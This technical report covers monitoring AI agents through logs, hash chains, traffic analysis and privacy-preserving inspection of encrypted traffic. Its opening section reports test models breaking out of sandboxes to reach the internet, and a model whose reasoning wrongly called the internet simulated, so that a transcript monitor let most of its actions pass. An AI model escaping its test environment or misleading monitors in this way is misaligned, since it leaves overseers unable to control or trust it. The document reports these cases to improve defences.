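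The records had existed for months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, Anthropic concluded that it and the firm that built the tests could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The first search missed an incident because the AI agent doing it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, according to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment. Staff came across the transcripts in August while collecting material for an outside review, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the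 same four incidents and none of similar or greater severity.

The assessment also tested whether an existing monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the first three. In the Mythos 5 case, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

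In another case, the monitor flagged a run that it would probably have missed if the model hadn't remarked in its reasoning on the harm it was doing. The tool calls and results alone didn't make the harm clear. An operator who receives only encrypted reasoning would not have seen this evidence, but would also not have seen the misleading excuse in the Mythos 5 case. Two cases are too few to show whether reasoning more often helps or misleads a monitor. An operator who can read the reasoning could run its monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

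Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run, at the same point as the hooks that Elastic used only for recording. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% in the third case. That run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block.

### What each record leaves out

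| Record | What it can contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network capture without keys | addresses, sizes and times of connections | all content; MCP calls over stdio; agents in a provider's cloud |
| Hooks in the agent program | tool calls, commands and file paths, including local ones | what a launched program does; agents without the hooks |
| MCP gateway | calls, arguments and results | stdio calls and direct connections that bypass it |
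| MCP server's own log | calls it received and what it did | calls to other servers; often the user's identity |
| Model provider's API log | prompts, proposed tool calls and returned results | whether the agent program carried out a call as written; what the tool did |

Anthropic now asks the outside firms that test its unreleased models to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity together. In the July incidents, a network log could have shown internet connections from a test that was supposed to have none, regardless of how the model's reasoning described them.

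### Chaining entries so that later edits show

A hash chain makes it possible to detect when someone who has broken into a logging system changes an entry. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and in a chain each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose the log records only the customer number from each lookup the agent makes. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the customer number, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 0.

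| Entry | Customer | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 31 × 0 + 212 = 212 | 212 |
| 2 | 340 | 31 × 212 + 340 = 6,912 | 930 |
| 3 | 341 | 31 × 930 + 341 = 29,171 | 258 |

If an intruder changes customer 340 to 350, the second hash should be 940, but the log contains 930. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the third hash should be 568, but the log contains 258. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third hash should then be 931.

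The intruder can recalculate every hash from the edited entry onwards and produce a chain without errors. The new chain would end in 568, so anyone who had saved the original final hash, 258, elsewhere would notice the change. The operator therefore has to copy the latest hash regularly to a system that the intruder can't reach. Even with a copy every minute, an intruder can still rewrite or delete the entries added since the last one.

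The toy function is easy to cheat, since putting customer 1,337 in the second entry would also give 930. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

A chain can't reveal an entry that the logging program never wrote. Suppose the hook fails when the agent looks up customer 341, and the agent's next lookup is customer 415. The third entry is then 415, with the hash 332, and every calculation in the log is correct. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the program numbers only the entries it writes. Elastic's accidents with the space in the path and the missing restart also left entries unwritten. An entry that was false when it was written also passes the check.

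To find missing entries, an operator needs a second record from a program that didn't fail in the same way. Elastic suggests looking for machines that have Cursor installed but send no events. That would catch hooks that never ran, but not individual calls missing from a log. To find those, the operator can compare the hook log with the provider's API log. If the API log has 41 proposed tool calls for a session and the hook log has 40, the operator can look for the missing one. It may be harmless, such as a call that the user refused. The comparison doesn't cover requests sent by a program that the agent started, because the model never proposed them and the hook never recorded them.

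## What encrypted traffic reveals without any key

Someone who taps an agent's connection without any keys or logs can still see metadata, including the size, time and direction of every record. Traffic analysis means inferring content or activity from this metadata. Researchers have used it to reconstruct parts of encrypted chatbot replies and to identify the model, agent or workflow behind the traffic. An authorised monitor could use the same methods without holding keys that a thief could steal.

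### How record sizes give away a streamed reply

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat services usually stream the reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own TLS record, the record's size reveals the token's length.

Suppose a model replies "The order has shipped", with one token per word, and the service wraps each token in 100 bytes of JSON. TLS adds another 22 bytes, as it did to the customer lookup in the first section.

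| Token | Length, including the space before it | Record size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 125 |
| order | 6 | 128 |
| has | 4 | 126 |
| shipped | 8 | 130 |

An eavesdropper who knows the service's format subtracts 122 from each size and gets 3, 6, 4 and 8. The eavesdropper can't identify the words from these lengths alone, since "His train got delayed" has the same lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Was Your Prompt?* how to pick out the most likely text.

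"What Was Your Prompt? A Remote Keylogging Attack on AI Assistants" describes an attack that uses a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into sentences. The model uses context from the surrounding sentences and is fine-tuned on the target assistant's writing style, because an assistant tends to reuse familiar phrases. According to the abstract, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Canale and Soulis cite the same work with figures of 27% and 53%.

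The attack worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, through both the browser and the API. The API result matters most for agents, because an agent program receives the model's replies through the API. Tool calls might be easier to guess than prose, since much of their JSON is the same every time. But the part an eavesdropper would most want, such as a customer's email address, is hard to work out from its length.

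### Finding a rare topic among thousands of conversations

An eavesdropper may be able to learn something about an encrypted conversation without reading it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an attack that uses the sizes and timing of packets in the streamed reply to infer only whether the conversation is about a chosen topic. In tests on 28 models from major providers, the attack often scored above 98% on a scale where a perfect classifier gets 100%.

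A classifier with such a score can still produce mostly false alarms if the topic is rare. Suppose an internet provider carries a million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are about money laundering. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so almost all the conversations it flagged would be about something else.

McDonald and Bar Or tested this case, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For many models, every conversation they flagged was on the topic, and they found 5% to 20% of all such conversations. In the example, the eavesdropper would get a list of 5 to 20 people, all correctly identified.

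A government looking for people to question could do a lot with that list, but it would be much less useful to a company that wanted to catch every misuse of its agents, because the company would miss at least 80 of the 100.

### Identifying the agent from its pauses and bursts

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots. An agent that makes pictures sends some text, then nothing while it makes the picture, then a large burst of data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to recognise agents by such patterns.

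Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised by users with their own instructions and tools. People reach all of them through the same website, so the server's name doesn't reveal which one they are using. The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, submitted them through an automated browser, and recorded the browser's internet traffic. AgentPrint divided each of the 7,311 recordings into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes going each way in each slice. A neural network then learned which counts belonged to which GPT.

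AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each agent's recordings that the system finds, and a perfect score is 1. When the test also included GPTs that AgentPrint had not been trained on, the score fell to 0.848. Both scores are based on everything the browser loaded during the conversation, including from other websites. When the system used only the connection to ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812.

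The test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. The prompts were designed to trigger each GPT's special functions, each recording covered one conversation with nothing else going on, and Zhang and colleagues discarded short, text-only conversations. GPTs that mostly wrote plain text were the hardest to tell apart, so someone who used one for a quick question would be harder to identify than the scores suggest.

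Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. They asked 49 volunteers which agents they would probably use at work, and simulated the mistakes AgentPrint would make in identifying those agents. The correct occupational group was among the system's top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Guessing managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers for everybody would have been right 67% of the time, because 33 of the 49 volunteers belonged to those three groups.

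### Identifying the model and the task

AgentPrint studied traffic between people and agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded the traffic between models and the people or agents that call them. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, for 60,000 conversations in total. They also had teams of two to five agents work on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts.

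The abstract gives higher accuracies than the detailed results do:

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy by chance | Abstract | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Type of prompt, out of 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of an agent team, out of 10 | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% |

The number of team runs also differs. The abstract gives 2,838, while the methods section gives 4,070 successful runs, 3,970 of them with usable recordings. Pouryousef and colleagues don't explain either difference. The 3,970 figure is safer because the methods section accounts for the failed and discarded runs, and the lower accuracies are safer because the paper describes the tests behind them.

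The 67.4% figure for the type of prompt is based on the model's replies alone. The length of the request is also a strong clue, since a request to summarise a text usually includes that text. With only the requests, the classifier was right 51.7% of the time. It most often confused programming with mathematics, where the models' replies had a similar rhythm.

The models differed in how fast they generated text and in how the server divided their replies into chunks. They were unusually easy to tell apart in this study because Pouryousef and colleagues ran ten fairly small open models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a list of models it had already learned. A commercial provider's servers are busy with other customers, and an eavesdropper may come across a model that isn't on the list. Accuracy fell only modestly with a longer list, from 98.5% for five models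 to 92.2% for twenty. It fell more when instructions were added before and after each prompt, from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The agent teams all used the same small Llama model, and their traffic never left the machine, so this test is weak evidence of how well the method would work across the internet. It does show that hiding message sizes isn't enough to conceal the task. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all the size information, the classifier still identified the task in 54.0% of cases for teams whose members all talked to each other, and in 58.7% for teams with a central planner. An eavesdropper who could see the sizes but watch only one agent would have been right 66.5% and 78.0% of the time, respectively.

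However, the patterns depended heavily on how the team was organised. A classifier was right 83% of the time when it was trained and tested on the same kind of team, but only 52% of the time when it was trained on one kind and tested on the other.

### Recognising a workflow that has run before

In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a series of tool calls over MCP. A client made 200 series of calls, in five classes, all to the same MCP server, so addresses could not distinguish the classes. A classifier using the sizes, timing and order of the messages identified the class 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

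This test was easy because each class was a fixed series of tools, and Dangol had given the tools clearly different response sizes. Dangol presents it as a check that the leak exists on MCP, and draws the main conclusions from more realistic traffic over A2A, an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents. That traffic came from published sample agents that called real OpenAI and Google models. The classifier sorted its 270 workflows into nine classes and was right 67% of the time, against 11% by chance.

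Dangol built each class in three versions, which called different combinations of agents. The classifier's accuracy fell to 18% on versions it hadn't been trained on, and it recognised nothing in seven of the nine classes. So an eavesdropper can recognise a workflow recorded earlier but can't usually infer the purpose of a new one.

Many company agents do the same job every day, so this is still a serious leak. It can also happen well before a workflow ends. On the A2A traffic, the classifier reached its full accuracy after seeing the first 40% of a workflow. In a separate test on a closed network, Dangol had a program watch the start of each workflow, predict whether the workflow was valuable, and try to claim a scarce resource before the agent could. The program beat the agent to every valuable item in 100 rounds, while guessing would have won about half. Dangol made up the resource for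 the test, but a real agent placing a bid could face the same problem.

Few companies can watch a whole network, but some can watch a large part of MCP traffic. Dangol looked up the 1,424 remote servers in the public MCP registry and found 75% of them on the networks of Cloudflare, Amazon and Google.

### Hiding the pattern, and what it costs

Padding would stop the attack on token lengths in the example above. Before encryption, the four messages are 103, 106, 104 and 108 bytes long. If the service pads each one to a multiple of 32 bytes, all four become 128 bytes long, and their encrypted records are all 150 bytes. The padding increases the total size of the messages by about 22%. The eavesdropper can still count the tokens and time them.

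A service can also batch tokens, sending several in one record. The eavesdropper then learns only their combined length, but the reader sees the reply arrive in larger steps. Dummy packets make it harder to count and time the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tried random padding, batching and dummy packets against their own attack, and found that each made the attack less accurate but none stopped it completely.

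Protecting a whole workflow is much more expensive. Dangol measured the cost on simulated workflows timed over a real connection, with six classes and a classifier retrained on the protected traffic:

| Defence | Workflows identified (17% by chance) | Data sent, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1.0 times |
| Padding messages to a few standard sizes | 99% | 1.5 times |
| Bursts of dummy packets | 98% | 1.2 times |
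| Equal-sized pieces at regular intervals, with new network identifiers for each workflow | 37% | 4.9 times |
| A constant stream that mixes real and dummy data | 23% | 16.2 times |
| The constant stream, with new identifiers for each workflow | 17% | 16.2 times |

Low-overhead padding fails here because the eavesdropper still has too many other clues, such as the timing of messages. In a related test, the classifier was right 84% of the time using only timing, and 45% of the time using only the number and order of messages. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, didn't help much either. It increased the average workflow's duration from 0.26 to 5.9 seconds, and the classifier still identified 98% of workflows.

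A company whose agents exchange 10 gigabytes a day would have to send 162 gigabytes for full protection. Few companies are likely to pay for that, and protecting only some servers helps little. When half of the servers in Dangol's simulation used the defence that sends data in equal-sized pieces at regular intervals, the classifier was still right 91% of the time.

According to Zhang and colleagues, major providers already use the lower-overhead measures of batching tokens and padding messages, for instance to multiples of 32 bytes, although the paper doesn't name the providers. Zhang and colleagues consider this largely effective against the reconstruction of text. These measures don't prevent an eavesdropper from recognising agents, since AgentPrint's results came from live ChatGPT traffic, with whatever protection OpenAI was using at the time.

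An agent's operator can hide token lengths from an eavesdropper without waiting for the provider, by having the agent program request the whole reply at once instead of streaming it. This suits most agents, since nobody needs to read their replies word by word as they arrive. The eavesdropper can still see the reply's total length and how long it took.

### Detecting agents without reading their messages

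Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about an agent's work even when its traffic is encrypted. The operator's own monitor can learn the same things more easily, because the operator knows which machines run agents and can run its own workflows to collect labelled examples for training a classifier.

Canale and Soulis are sceptical of using traffic analysis to find unapproved agents in a company. It requires a place on the network to capture packets and a classifier trained for each agent and provider, and it produces a probability without identifying the program or the user. They also point out that inferring the topics of conversations is uncomfortably close to reading them.

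Agent Detector is a tool that runs on Windows machines and reads no prompts, replies or file contents. It checks which programs are running, which addresses they are connected to, and which AI tools are installed or configured. If a program is connected to a known model service and has also started a command shell, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent. It identifies model services from a list of 184 host names and address ranges.

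The list is necessary because an agent can behave exactly like an ordinary program. Canale and Soulis wrote a small Python agent that kept a connection open to a model's API and sent commands to a shell. They then ran the same script with the address of the software repository PyPI in place of the model's. Both runs had the same processes, kind of connection and timing, so a detector that ignores the name of the remote service has to flag both or neither.

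Canale and Soulis's test bench had 12 synthetic agents, nine ordinary workloads, and three AI programs that weren't agents. The ordinary workloads included three such copies of agents, along with common developer tasks such as downloading and building software. They ran the tests five times on one laptop. For comparison, they wrote a simple behavioural rule that flags any interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and a shell running beneath it. The rule caught nine of the 12 agents but also flagged four of the nine ordinary workloads: all three copies and a routine software installation. Agent Detector caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the ordinary workloads.

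That perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the tool after seeing its mistakes on the same bench, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. They also tested an agent that worked in short bursts and closed its connection after each one. When they scanned it at random moments, Agent Detector found it in only 15 of 40 scans. The tool always missed an agent that used an unlisted relay, one that ran for five seconds between scans, and one inside a Linux virtual machine.

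The short delay before each scan mattered because Agent Detector can name a service behind a shared content delivery network only while Windows still has the DNS lookup cached. To measure how long that lasts, Canale and Soulis had agents hold connections to four providers behind such networks open for six minutes. All the connections stayed open, but after 295 seconds the tool could no longer name any of the services. It could no longer name OpenAI after about a minute.

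In normal use the tool scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that opened one connection to such a provider and kept using it. Connections to Anthropic's API don't have this problem, because Anthropic publishes the addresses reserved for it. An operator could also record DNS lookups continuously, which would catch agents active only between scans but would produce far more data to store.

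Richer behavioural clues might still separate agents from their copies. A model's streamed reply has a distinctive rhythm, which the attacks on chatbots exploit, and a download from PyPI would look different. Canale and Soulis accept this possibility and leave it for later work. They couldn't have tested it on real services with their bench, because the agents used invalid API keys and received only error messages.

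### What the monitor can conclude about a single call

Agent Detector can show that a program is probably an agent, which helps a company that doesn't know what its staff are running. An investigator usually has a narrower question, such as which customer the sales agent looked up at 14:02.

In the first section, that lookup produced a record of 556 bytes. A lookup of any other 15-character email address would produce a record of the same size. So would a call to a tool named delete_customer with an 11-character address, because that tool's name is two characters longer and appears twice in the request. The size of the reply might distinguish these cases, but only if the monitor had information on what each tool returns for each customer.

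A classifier wouldn't solve this problem. It works best on workflows it has seen many times, but monitoring is mostly meant to catch an agent doing something else. If a hidden instruction made the sales agent look up the wrong customer, the traffic would probably resemble a normal lookup. If it made the agent do something completely new, the classifier would have no earlier examples to match. Dangol's classifier was right 18% of the time on an unfamiliar version of a workflow.

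The monitor could instead raise an alert whenever traffic matches no known workflow. This is sensible, but neither Dangol nor Pouryousef and colleagues tested it on agents that had been misled. It would also raise alerts whenever staff gave an agent a new kind of job. Canale and Soulis mention another clue, the ClientHello pattern that Durumeric and colleagues used to detect proxies. A monitor could use this pattern to detect an unfamiliar library on a machine that normally runs only one agent program, although the pattern wouldn't reveal what that program sent.

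Metadata is more useful for catching a false or incomplete log. Suppose an agent's session log contains a single customer lookup, while the tap recorded 40 megabytes going from the agent's machine to an address the company has never used. The log is clearly missing something, but the investigator would still need the keys or a copy of the messages to find out what was sent.

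## Checking encrypted traffic while limiting what the monitor learns

Many rules about agents concern only a small part of each message. To check that the sales agent never deletes a customer record, a monitor needs only the name of the tool in each request. A decrypting proxy reads the whole message, including the customer's details and the access token. Researchers have designed several ways for a monitor to check a rule while reading less of the message. They tested these methods mostly on web pages and DNS lookups, but an agent's requests to an MCP server are also HTTP traffic, so the results apply fairly well to agents.

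### Separate keys for separate parts of a message

In *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)*, Naylor, Schomp and colleagues (2015) changed TLS so that a connection can include middleboxes with limited rights. The endpoints divide their data into parts called contexts, each with its own keys. For HTTP, Naylor and colleagues expected four contexts to be enough: request headers, request body, response headers and response body.

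The client and the server each make half of every context key. Each sends its half to a middlebox only if it agrees that the middlebox should read that context, and the middlebox needs both halves to do so. A bank's server could therefore block a middlebox that the customer's browser had approved.

Permission to read the traffic is separate from permission to change it. Every record has three authentication tags: one made with a key that only the endpoints hold, one for middleboxes that may change the data, and one for middleboxes that may only read it. If a read-only middlebox alters a record, it can't compute the other two tags, so the receiver detects the change. Exported session keys don't provide this protection, because anyone who can use them to read traffic can also forge it.

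In the customer lookup, a monitor with the key for the request headers could read the tool's name in the Mcp-Name header but not the email address in the body. It could also read the access token, which normally travels in a header, so the operator would want to put the token in a separate context.

The extra keys add little delay. With one middlebox and up to nine contexts, the first byte of data arrived after four round trips between client and server, the same as with ordinary TLS or a decrypting proxy. More contexts added round trips until Naylor and colleagues turned off a network setting that holds back small packets. Their prototype lacked forward secrecy because it used a simpler method of sending keys to middleboxes, but the design provides it.

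mcTLS was less secure than its designers thought, and they had argued for its security only informally. *A Formal Treatment of Accountable Proxying over TLS*, by Bhargavan, Boureanu and colleagues, showed that a network attacker could mislead a middlebox about which server was at the other end of the connection. A firewall that treats trusted sites leniently might then let through malware from an untrusted one. The paper also showed that a party with only a reading key could sometimes get another middlebox to accept altered data. Bhargavan and colleagues designed a replacement that keeps limited rights but is built from standard TLS connections, and they proved it secure under a formal definition.

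Other successors dealt with different weaknesses. In maTLS (2019), every middlebox has its own certificate, which the client can check along with the server's. mbTLS, which Naylor (2017) helped to design, works with existing TLS endpoints and lets the parties discover middleboxes while they connect.

The main obstacle to mcTLS is that both endpoints must change to support it. A company that runs both the sales agent and its MCP server could install mcTLS on both. But a model provider would have to support it for thousands of customers and decide whether to trust each one's middleboxes. Poh, Divakaran and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Encrypted Traffic Inspection over Network Middleboxes*, say their industry contacts consider it infeasible to require such changes, and they doubt that large web companies have any incentive to make them.

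### Matching keywords without decrypting

A monitor that only looks for known words may not need to read any of the message. In *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015), the sender transmits each message twice, once over ordinary TLS and once as a series of separately encrypted words. The monitoring middlebox compares the encrypted words with encrypted keywords from its rules. It learns where a keyword occurs but can't read the rest.

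In a toy version of the matching, suppose "delete" is word number 5, "find" is number 8, and the endpoints share the secret key 17. To encrypt a word, the sender multiplies its number by 17, raises the result to a power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The power is 2 the first time a word appears, 3 the second time, and so on. The middlebox has a rule against "delete", for which it holds 17 × 5 = 85. It uses this to calculate the encrypted form of the next "delete".

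| Word sent | Number × 17, mod 101 | Power | Value sent | Middlebox's prediction for "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 85 | 2 | 54 | 54, a match |
| find | 35 | 2 | 13 | 45, no match |
| delete | 85 | 3 | 45 | 45, a match |

Because the power changes, the two copies of "delete" look different, so someone without the 85 can't tell that the sender repeated a word. After each match, the middlebox calculates its next prediction. It never has to try every rule on every word, so a long list of rules barely slows it down.

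Dividing 85 by 5 reveals the toy example's key, 17. BlindBox uses AES, a standard cipher, instead of multiplication and powers, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an AES key from a word and its encrypted form.

The middlebox still has to get the encrypted form of each keyword, and this step uses the most resources. The middlebox must not learn the endpoints' key, and the endpoints must not learn its rules, which security companies sell and attackers would like to see. BlindBox uses a garbled circuit, a scrambled copy of the encryption function with the key built in, which the middlebox can run on one keyword without learning the key. Both endpoints must make and send the same circuit, so that one dishonest endpoint can't supply a faulty one. They need a new circuit for every keyword on every connection.

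Sherry and colleagues measured the setup time on a fast local network. Each circuit took 599 kilobytes, which gives the amounts in the last column:

| Keywords | Setup time | Circuits sent by each endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 seconds | 6 megabytes |
| 100 | 1.6 seconds | 60 megabytes |
| 1,000 | 9.5 seconds | 600 megabytes |
| about 10,000, from 3,000 intrusion-detection rules | 97 seconds | 6 gigabytes |

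An ordinary TLS connection took 0.073 seconds to set up in the same test. A company that only wants to watch for ten forbidden tools could accept a setup time of two thirds of a second, especially if its agent keeps one connection open all day. Later designs reduce the setup time for longer lists. *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces a line of these designs back to PrivDPI, which in 2019 introduced a more practical way to prepare the encrypted rules.

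The encrypted words also add to the amount of data sent. In its most thorough mode, BlindBox encrypts the eight bytes starting at each position in the message and sends five bytes for each. The 534-byte customer lookup has 527 such positions, so it would need another 2,635 bytes. A second mode encrypts only pieces that begin or end at punctuation or a space. The median popular website needed four times as much data as usual in the thorough mode and 2.5 times as much in the second. In a test on recorded attacks, the second mode caught 99% of the rule violations that an ordinary detector found.

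Splitting keywords into eight-byte pieces can reveal more to the monitor than the operator intended. BlindBox would search for delete_customer as "delete_c" and "customer". The second piece also occurs in find_customer, so the monitor would get a partial match on every harmless customer lookup.

Exact keyword matching could handle all the parental filters and document watermarks that Sherry and colleagues examined, but only 29% to 67% of the rules in four intrusion-detection sets. The remaining rules needed pattern matching or scripts. To support them, BlindBox has a mode in which a keyword match also gives the middlebox the key to the whole connection. An operator could use this mode to read an agent's messages only after a forbidden word appears. However, a badly chosen keyword would expose a lot of innocent traffic, so the operator needs somebody other than the monitor's administrator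 to approve the keyword list.

Like mcTLS, BlindBox requires new software at both ends. It also requires at least one end to be honest, because the receiver checks the sender by encrypting the words again and comparing the result with what the sender transmitted. If a hidden instruction makes an agent upload files to the attacker's server, neither end is honest, and the two can agree on a fake set of words.

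### Proving that a request obeys a rule

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both requirements. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses them to let a client prove that an encrypted message obeys a network's policy. The server runs ordinary TLS 1.3 and receives no sign that anyone is checking.

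One of their cases involved an allowed host. Oblivious DNS-over-HTTPS is a privacy system in which the client sends an encrypted DNS lookup to a relay and names the server that should answer it. Someone watching the network sees only the relay's address. A school that allows only servers with a content filter can't tell which one a pupil's computer has chosen. With a zero-knowledge middlebox, the check works like this:

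1. The computer downloads the policy, which says that the request must name filter.example.net.
2. It connects to the relay over TLS. It sends the middlebox a hash of the session key and a proof that the key really came from this handshake.
3. It encrypts its request and sends the ciphertext with a second proof. This shows that the key behind the hash decrypts the ciphertext into a request that names filter.example.net.
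4. The middlebox checks the proof and forwards the ciphertext.

To make such a proof, software first turns the check into equations. Suppose each host name stands for a number and filter.example.net is 15. Let *x* be the number of the requested host minus 15, and let *y* be the answer, with 1 for allowed and 0 for refused. Two equations force the right answer:

*y* · *x* = 0

*w* · *x* = 1 − *y*

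Here *w* is a helper value that the client may choose. If the client requests host 15, then *x* is 0 and the second equation becomes 0 = 1 − *y*, so *y* must be 1. If it requests host 19, then *x* is 4 and the first equation makes *y* equal to 0, whatever *w* the client chooses. The proof shows that the client knows values that satisfy all the equations and produce the answer 1, without revealing those values.

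For a longer list, the client can use a hash tree, in which pairs of entries are hashed together until one value remains. Proving that a host is among 1,000 entries takes about ten hashes. Grubbs and colleagues had not built this for allowed hosts, so their version accepted only one host. They did build the opposite check, which proves that a name is not on a list of two million blocked sites.

Most of the work is decryption, which took about 380,000 of the roughly 480,000 multiplications in the allowed-host proof for a 500-byte message. Finding the host name took about 15,000 and comparing it about 85,000. The proof has to include the decryption because the client could otherwise prove something about a different message. With TLS 1.3's ciphers, a dishonest client could construct one ciphertext that decrypts to different messages under two keys, then send the forbidden message and prove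 that the other one is harmless. Tying the key to the recorded handshake, as in step 2, prevents this.

Making the proof for the key took about 14 seconds per connection on an eight-core cloud machine, and making the allowed-host proof took another 6.4 seconds per request. The middlebox checked each 128-byte proof in at most 5 milliseconds. The client also had to store 61 megabytes of data to make the allowed-host proofs.

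### Faster proofs, and what long prompts would cost

Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, brought the time down with a different proof method and simpler equations. They tested it on DNS lookups of 255 bytes, with the list of two million blocked sites:

| Method | Delay added to each lookup |
|---|---|
| Grubbs and colleagues' method, estimated for the same hardware | about 1.2 seconds |
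| Zombie | about 0.4 seconds |
| Zombie, with part of the proof prepared in advance | about 0.25 seconds |
| Zombie, with the proof checked after the message has left | none |

The client can prepare part of the proof in advance because the cipher generates a string of random-looking bytes from the key and the record number, then combines them with the message. The client can generate these bytes, and prove that it did so correctly, before it knows what it will send.

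Checking a message after it is sent removes the delay but lets forbidden messages out. The middlebox can then only cut off the client, which is little use if the agent has already sent out, for example, a customer database. An agent that waits several seconds for each reply from its model could easily tolerate a 0.4-second delay, so an operator has little reason to take this risk with short tool calls.

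The customer lookup is 534 bytes long, about the size of the messages in these tests. An agent could prove that its Mcp-Name header is find_customer, and an MCP server would reject the request if the body contained a different tool name. Unlike hooks and application logs, the proof remains reliable even if an attacker controls the agent's machine, because making a valid proof of a false statement is infeasible. The attacker could still encrypt a message and hide it inside a permitted one, and Grubbs and colleagues deliberately don't try to stop determined users from doing this.

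Prompts are much longer than tool calls, so proofs about them would take longer. The Zombie tests also included five Microsoft rules that look for text resembling bank account, passport, tax, social security and driver's licence numbers. Proving that a message contained none of these took 0.2 seconds for 100 bytes and 6.4 seconds for 2,000 bytes, or 2 to 3 milliseconds per byte. At that rate, a prompt of 50,000 bytes would need 100 to 160 seconds. The agent sends the whole conversation again at each step, so it would have to produce such a proof many times in one task.

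The middlebox could check at most 380 of the short DNS messages per second, even when it handled proofs in batches of 64. This would be enough for a company with a few hundred agents if the company demanded proofs only for tool calls. The proofs had also grown to about 30 kilobytes each, which matters little on a local network.

### Inspection by a program that outsiders can identify

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave contains. An operator could use this to inspect an agent's traffic as follows:

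1. The operator publishes the monitoring program, and its staff or an outside auditor examine the code and compute its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into an enclave. It signs the program's hash, together with a public key that the program has just generated, using a key from the manufacturer.
3. The agent's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.
4. It encrypts the session keys for its connection with the program's public key and sends them to the enclave.
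5. The program decrypts copies of the agent's packets, applies its rules and releases only the result, such as "request 7 called find_customer, allowed".

The administrator learns the result but not the customer's email address. The server needs no changes, because the keys come from the agent's side. If a key is wrong by accident, the authentication tags in the records won't verify, but a dishonest agent could build a ciphertext that decrypts to two messages under different keys and send the key that reveals the harmless one. To rule this out, the program can require the agent's private number from the handshake instead of the session keys. It then checks that number against the public value in the recorded ClientHello and derives the session keys itself.

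Researchers have placed the enclave in several places. EndBox runs it on the client's machine. SafeBricks and ShieldBox, which Poh and colleagues survey, run it at a cloud provider that the company doesn't want to trust with its traffic. *And Then There Were More* (2017), the technical report on mbTLS, raises the same concern about outsourced middleboxes.

The program in the enclave handles plaintext, so it avoids the slow proofs and the extra encrypted words. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues concede that this approach promises good performance but reject it because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring a processor's power consumption. The danger is greatest when the enclave is meant to keep out someone who has access to the hardware. A company might accept that risk if it mainly wants to stop its own administrators from browsing through messages,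 but it has more reason to hesitate if it fears a cloud provider or a government with physical access to the machine.

An attestation identifies the program's code but doesn't show that the program works properly. Somebody still has to check that it finds what it should and doesn't release whole messages along with its results. Every update changes the hash and needs a new approval.

### Proving to an outsider what a server sent

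A company might have to prove to someone else what a server sent its agent. Suppose the sales agent deletes a customer's record, and the company says the model's reply called for the deletion. A decrypted recording of the reply wouldn't convince the model's provider or a court, because the company could have forged it with the session keys.

TLSNotary, DECO and Reclaim are tools for this problem. Luo, Jia and colleagues, in *Proxying Is Enough*, describe the aim of such systems as convincing an outside verifier that data came from a particular TLS server, without giving the verifier the client's password or other credentials. In DECO, the verifier takes part in the connection but sees no plaintext:

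1. The agent and the verifier jointly act as the TLS client. Each holds a share of the session key, in the way that 6 and 9 are shares of 15, and neither has the whole key.
2. They compute the encrypted request together, using a method that keeps each party's share secret from the other. The server sees a normal TLS connection.
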